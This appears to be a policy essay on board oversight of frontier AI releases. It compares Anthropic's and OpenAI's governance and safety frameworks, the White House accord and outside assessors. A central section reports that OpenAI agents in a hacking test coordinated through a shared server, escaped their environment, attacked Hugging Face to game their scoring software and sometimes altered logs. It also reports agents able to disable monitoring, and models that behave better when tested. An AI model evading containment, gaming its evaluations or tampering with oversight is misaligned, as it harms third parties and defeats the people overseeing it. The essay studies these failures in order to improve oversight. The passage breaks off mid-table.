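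Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus gives the seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That lets them choose three of the seven directors. If all seven vote, the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the founders' three only by voting together, because a single defection would give the founders' side a majority of four to three.

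NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main power is to replace directors, and the new board could then overrule or dismiss him. That may be too slow if the trustees hear of a problem a few days before a launch.

The prospectus also disclosed that the board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience of running a business that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man made his career in AI. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed what papers the committee receives, who writes them or whether it must approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed,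 had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. The board could still order managers to hold a model back, because like any Delaware board it has general authority over the business.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. They had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Directors therefore saw management's case for a release, but management did not need their approval.

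Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version added regular risk reports, which give directors a fuller document to question, but dropped the commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. itbb's essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that neither this policy nor the trust is now set up to stop the next model before release.

The trustees may be better informed than their limited powers suggest. An unnamed source quoted by the reporter Weinberg said they often attend board meetings and advise on safety. According to *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, the trust can also request an outside review of the risk reports. If so, it could get a second opinion without management's consent, though it would still have to persuade the directors to act on it.

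Founders and shareholders can also remove the trust. Before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that removal now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one co-founder can therefore block its removal. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could still ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The blogger thezvi reads the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

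Anthropic's co-founders each hold a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake when they helped reverse their board's decision in 2023. But Amodei promised on the day of the share sale to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who bought after reading that warning would have weaker grounds to complain about a delay.

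In April 2026 Anthropic held back general release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped, as did the company's sense that it was ahead of its competitors. The episode shows that Anthropic's management can restrain itself at some commercial cost, but not what would happen if management wanted to release a model and the directors did not.

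### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers have said much less about their boards. In the safety frameworks they had published by 2025, Google DeepMind assigned reviews to internal safety councils, Meta left the decision to a leadership group, and Microsoft left it to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Microsoft also said that its framework was subject to internal audit and board oversight, but gave little detail about either.

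In the table, "undisclosed" means that the company does not appear to have published the information.

| Company | Who decides on a release | What directors receive, and from whom | Who else could halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, advised by a staff group | Safety assessments, monitoring reports and briefings; authors undisclosed | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
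| Anthropic | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 policy; unclear from the prospectus | Management's decision and supporting reports under the 2025 policy; the safety committee's papers are undisclosed | The board, or the trust by replacing directors |
| Google | Internal councils review the risks; final decision-maker unclear | Undisclosed | The board of its parent, Alphabet |
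| Meta | A leadership group | Undisclosed | The board |
| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The board of its parent, SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Undisclosed | The board |

The last column shows only formal authority. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15 per cent of its shares, according to Weinberg, and Elon Musk has shares with extra votes at SpaceX. Directors who blocked a release that either man wanted could lose their seats. The boards of Google and Microsoft divide their time between AI and many other products, so directors may not hear about a safety problem with one model unless somebody has decided beforehand that they must be told.

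### Twelve safety frameworks compared

The most systematic comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers the written promises of twelve companies. The companies published these documents after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they had pledged to explain how they would manage catastrophic risks.

The researchers based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A company could score anywhere from 0 per cent on a criterion, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if its commitment was exemplary. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

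| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The governance group included board oversight, audit and who makes decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it resembles the chief risk officer's post in the studies of US banks.

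A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would score 75 per cent, almost four times the median. The gap was smaller in the other three groups of criteria, probably because companies can borrow more from older industries for governance than for the technical analysis of AI risks.

These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company with diligent internal auditors would still score zero if it didn't mention them in its framework. The researchers also gave no credit for commitments in other documents, such as OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework,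 and G42 came third overall with 24 per cent.

Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The study is therefore a poor guide to which company is safest, and is best used to see what outsiders can hold each company to.

Some of the study's results are out of date. The study scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, and Anthropic has since disclosed its board's safety committee. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those laws.

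Not For Private Gain considers the new document weaker. For example, the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The older framework had not changed between April 2025 and September 2026, so it did not reflect the safety committee's agreed power to halt a release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update that framework.

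### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. National Law Review describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the possibility that a model breaks into computer systems.
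2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether managers fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that managers deal with the problems.

The arrangement resembles what advocates of independent risk assessment want for refineries and mines. Few of the companies had publicly promised it before.

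But the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will publish the results. National Law Review regards these gaps as the accord's main weakness. Each company can apparently choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The accord also does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, or whether directors will see the auditor's full report or a summary from management.

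The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

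OpenAI has already named four outside assessors, and Anthropic has a board committee that could take on the work. OpenAI's choice of committee is less obvious because its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and includes Kolter and Christiano, belongs to the foundation. OpenAI's agreement with California also requires an audit and risk committee of independent directors on the company's board, though Not For Private Gain could not confirm in September that one existed. A firm hired at the end of December will have had about a month to examine anything, so the directors' first meetings will probably deal more with the auditors' plans than with their findings.

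## What reached the top before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, sometimes for days. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

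Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, gives dates for those signs and some indication of who knew about them. Readers can therefore trace warnings through a frontier AI company, much as public inquiries did at BP and Pike River. But this is the company's own account, and no public inquiry has checked it.

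### The chronology

The table follows OpenAI's report. The "shared server" supplied software to the agents' test environments.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents on the shared server | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents were using the server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team, which OpenAI has not named | Undisclosed |
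| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call response staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The server failed, and responders found an administrator-level intrusion | Incident responders | Rebuilt the server and told the maker of its software about the flaw |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
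| 8 to 13 July | Agents regained internet access and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Staff who learned of the announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised a new alert | Incident responders | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
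| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Responders and, during the response, executives | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

### Where the warnings stopped

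OpenAI has not said whether the team that noticed the agents' messages in May told anyone else. A fair number of staff seem to have known something about the problem. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying "related incidents have been happening for a while".

On 27 June, the on-call staff had connected the alert to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. But they were watching a test of hacking ability, so signs of hacking may have seemed normal. OpenAI has since said that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist could reasonably have seen a noisy test, while a researcher who studies whether models follow instructions might have seen a loss of control.

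After the server failed a week later, responders found the intrusion, took the server offline and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed, although on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI has not explained why the finding did not reach the leaders. In the petrol tank example, the engineer's warning did reach the site manager, who discounted it.

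The decision to resume testing on 7 July was probably the last good chance to prevent the attack. Anyone who thought the problem was a flaw in one server had reason to believe the repair had solved it, but someone who also knew that agents had been co-operating for weeks to get around their restrictions would have had reason to expect another attempt. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

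Even a conscientious routine safety summary might have come too late. The first break-in at Hugging Face happened 46 days after the May sighting and 14 days after the June alert. If a board receives a report every 91 days, the chance that one falls due is about 50 per cent in a 46-day period and about 15 per cent in a 14-day period. With monthly reports, one would have fallen due in the first period, but the chance of one in the second would still have been less than even. A board that wants to hear of such events in time needs a rule that certain findings be reported to it immediately.

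Better indicators might also have helped. After the attack, OpenAI searched the training records of the model mainly responsible and found that, in one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level. But the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A board shown only the overall rate would have seen no sign of this rise, much as the problem with the petrol tanks did not show in the company-wide test figures.

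OpenAI did not have those figures before the attack. It had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI now says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, but OpenAI developed that version knowing what had happened, so the claim doesn't show how well the software would detect an unfamiliar problem.

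OpenAI now also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, a drawback that high reliability organisations accept in order to respond to weak signals.

OpenAI is also drawing up rules on which events staff must escalate and who may approve a restart. The plan it published in August does not specify which events staff must report to the board or its Safety and Security Committee.

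The closest industrial comparison is BP's Texas City refinery, where releases from the vent stack had gone uninvestigated. At both companies, earlier escapes through the same equipment were the best warning of the later one, and work continued after them. But BP's senior managers had read about the refinery's decline and cut costs anyway, whereas OpenAI says the relevant leaders had not understood the warning. The refinery also deteriorated over years and people died there, while OpenAI had less than seven weeks from the first sighting and nobody was hurt.

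A faulty gauge can mislead a refinery's operators, but the material it measures cannot deliberately alter the reading. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the software scoring the test. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs its scoring and monitoring systems relied on. But California's attorney general has since pointed to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Directors of an AI company therefore need to ask whether a model could have affected the evidence about it, as well as whether managers have filtered that evidence.

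### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the breach. It also said in the technical report that its repairs had been subject to review through its usual safety governance process. That process includes the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders.

No published source appears to show that anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain reached the same conclusion in September and asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to explain how it had kept the committee informed.

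The committee probably did not know about the message board, because it depends largely on the company for information and the company's incident-response leaders did not know either. The only regular reports to executives that OpenAI mentions came after the response began. Kolter's right to see the directors' papers would not have helped if nobody had sent the directors anything. The committee might still have heard about the server failure, which responders had formally treated as a security incident.

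If the committee heard nothing, OpenAI's main problem was that the information was not passed up, and a rule about what staff must report could fix much of it. If the committee knew about the intrusion and accepted the restart, more reporting would not have been enough, because the problem was judgement. OpenAI has not published the scope of the committee's approval right, so the committee may have had no authority over the restart even if it knew about the intrusion.

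### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

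The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. Many people had thought the purpose was to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended.

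OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives them as 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives a wider range, 26 June to 13 July, with most of the work focused on the last seven days. METR's statement, reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, excludes from the review the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

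The main period under review therefore began on the day testing resumed, after staff had passed up their chances to stop it. Even if the wider range is correct, the reviewers studied how agents behaved, not why staff had let the test continue. OpenAI's own report remains the main source on who knew what. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

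In other respects the review was more independent than most of the industrial assessments. METR took no payment from OpenAI and published its findings, so directors could read them without going through management. METR said OpenAI had made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions other than those it noted. The reviewers also got more access than they had planned for. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the full report as saying that they had planned two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data.

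The narrow scope matters most if directors treat the review as an independent account of the whole incident. BP's independent expert could not warn about offshore drilling because his job covered only refineries, and METR could not judge how OpenAI had handled warnings that METR had not been asked to examine. METR has since called for broader investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review them, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

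### Safety staff and the dismissals

OpenAI's Preparedness team had been responsible for tracking catastrophic risks since 2023, but the company reorganised this work more than a year before the breach. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the team's head had left the post, and that OpenAI had spread the work across several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July attack.

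There is no evidence that either change caused staff to miss the warnings. Spreading the work could have made it less clear who should act on an unfamiliar danger, though it could also have put safety specialists closer to the models. Since the breach, OpenAI has acknowledged that it needs to make clearer who is responsible for incidents that cross the boundaries between safety, security and research.

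Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

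OpenAI denied that its dismissal of three safety researchers had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a further breach of trust that their public letter did not mention. It also said it was committed to working with outside assessors and was completing contracts with them.

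Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a respected safety organisation. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking candidly to an assessor, especially if the rules are unclear. The assessor would then have to rely more on the documents managers provide.

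The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and warned that their dismissals were frightening former colleagues. The directors have therefore heard the complaint directly rather than through management. Unlike the public, they can also ask to see the evidence behind the dismissals.

### Incidents elsewhere

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Not For Private Gain reports that both companies had accidentally left the models in environments not sealed off, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of theirs. It is unclear when managers or directors at Anthropic or Meta first knew.

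METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness, and companies that search their records carefully will find more, so the number each company reports is a poor guide to which is safest. A board could learn more from how long its company took to discover each incident and whether employees had noticed it earlier.

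### The state investigations and California's lawsuit

Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, and California served a subpoena on 1 October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had served one too. Delaware and California have a particular interest in how OpenAI's board handled the breach, because both had allowed the company to restructure on conditions that included the Safety and Security Committee's powers.

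California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, which OpenAI did not cover in its August report on the Hugging Face attack.

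California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The incidents are not all confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The gap in public disclosure also doesn't show that OpenAI kept the other incidents from its directors.

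OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from any unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the penalties.

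California's lawsuit names two defendants, the company and the OpenAI Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, the state may be able to obtain its minutes and papers if the case continues. Those records could show whether anyone told the committee about the agents before Hugging Face announced the attack.

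## What a board would need before approving an AI release

Directors of a frontier AI company can use much of what refining and mining companies have learned about people, because managers can filter bad news in either kind of company. They can use less of what those companies have learned about measurement, because engineers have inspected boilers and dams for more than a century, while researchers began testing AI models for dangerous abilities only recently.

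### What carries over from refineries and mines

Most of what an AI company's directors know about a model comes from the people who built it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them only what they seem to want to hear. He adds that the researchers who develop a model often test it too. These researchers have strong reasons to release it quickly, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result, much as the site manager in the petrol tank example settled on a loose wire as the explanation.

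The pressure to release a model may be stronger than the pressure to keep a refinery running. A refinery that closes for a month loses that month's output, but its customers will still want petrol afterwards, whereas an AI company that waits a month may lose customers to a competitor's newer model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a month is more than a quarter of the time between them. Schuett expects the same pressure to affect promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

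Remedies that deal with who writes the board's papers, who reads them and who can stop the work should therefore suit an AI company about as well as they suit a mine.

### Where the comparison fails

The main difficulty for a board is that AI companies have few past accidents to learn from and no settled way to assess risk. Two engineers may disagree about whether a dam needs a factor of safety of 1.05 or 1.3, but they agree on what they are calculating. Schuett notes that many AI risks have no precedent, so companies have to rely on forecasts, and that their methods look much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. In September 2026, Anka Reuel of Stanford University said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that nobody had yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems properly, and that results become less reliable when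 several agents work together.

Models also change faster than anyone can study them. A tailings review board can follow one dam for decades, but an AI company may replace its model three times between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues think that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways to get past its safeguards, and that findings about who makes decisions last longer.

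Unlike a relief valve, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, some AI models recognise that they are being tested and may behave better because of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more optimistic, telling NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. If he is right, a model that recognises tests is not necessarily pursuing such a goal, but its good results are still weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

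The danger can also arise before there is a release to vote on, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, though not ones that could withstand strong security measures. Gomez and colleagues say outside assessments have largely left out internal use. If a board votes only on releases, a model may have been in use inside the company for months before the board considers it.

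Directors of an AI company have one advantage over those of a mining company, which cannot test a dam on only a few of the people who live below it. An AI company can give a model to a small group of customers, watch what happens and withdraw it. It loses this option if it publishes the model for anyone to download because, as Schuett observes, nobody can take back a model after that.

### Internal auditors

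Schuett proposes that AI companies set up the kind of internal audit unit that most listed companies already have. He distinguishes its job from that of a chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risk is. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, especially which dangers it left out. They could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also take reports from whistleblowers and interview employees to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the paperwork. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice.

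Gomez and colleagues turn the proposal into a set of choices, beginning with what to audit:

- At the level of the model, auditors check whether tests reveal its real abilities and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests.
- At the level of the surrounding systems, they check whether monitoring software raises useful alerts and whether staff can contain a problem.
- At the level of governance, they check who can approve a release, who can override a warning and what the board hears.

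Governance is the cheapest of these to audit, but the results can mislead. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had not fixed known weaknesses. At OpenAI, an audit of the surrounding systems would probably have been the most useful before the Hugging Face attack, because it could have found that the software for reading the agents' reasoning was not running on the hacking tests.

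Choosing the auditor is harder. Employees have security clearance and know how the company works, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This protects secrets, though the specialists may end up relying on the company's answers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

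A quick internal review takes six to eight weeks, or about 40 to 50 per cent of the time between major releases. Auditors would therefore have to start while the company was still training the model. Annual audits are better suited to matters that change more slowly, such as who has the power to stop a test.

Internal auditors are useful to a board mainly because they can in principle see everything. Their main weakness is that their careers may depend on the executives they criticise, unless the board controls their pay and dismissal.

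### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its internal models and systems. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. They will test four claims:

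1. Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a good format for directors, because each claim is specific enough for an assessor to show that it is wrong.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run. The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training.

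thezvi welcomes the work but considers it far short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI agreed to. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That would be more useful to a board than another test of the model.

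The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying part of the agreements. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Under these rules, the engineer in the petrol tank example might have had to raise her doubts with the assessor in front of the people who had dismissed them. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

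OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the other accounts describe similar limits on access.

The rules on publication are better than they were a few months earlier. In a trial that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring software but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not say what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo can now explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a cut only because a finding is unfavourable.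 Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Directors can already see confidential information, so they do not need to accept the same limits as the public. OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee could ask for every unedited report, including employee statements that OpenAI would not confirm. The published accounts of the agreements do not mention any duty to send the directors these reports.

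Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside assessors often get little time and limited information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. NPR learned of the shortfall from SecureBio's disclosure, and a manager could easily leave such information out of a board paper.

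### Anthropic, Accenture and commercial ties

Anthropic has announced that it will give its assessor wider access than OpenAI's signed agreements provide, but the assessor it chose has commercial ties to the company. On 18 September 2026 it said that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about building and releasing models, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

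Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and could lose that business if it is too critical in this work. Neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its announcement. TÜV SÜD had a similar conflict at Brumadinho.

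On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition if its other work for Anthropic counts as significant.

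Goodfire's independence is also open to question. thezvi likens its agreement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, which counts in its favour, but its findings will go mainly to the OpenAI researchers it is helping.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Anthropic is discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself. But METR has disclosed that it values free access to companies' products and unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A board should still ask assessors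 to disclose their access and personal ties, because an assessor can have a conflict of interest without being paid.

The table compares the arrangements on the four kinds of independence. Accounts of OpenAI's agreements do not cover what, if anything, it pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire.

| | Who appoints and pays | Who receives the findings | What the assessor may see | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
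| Internal audit, as proposed | The company pays; the auditors answer to the board | The board | Everything, in principle | The board approves the plan |
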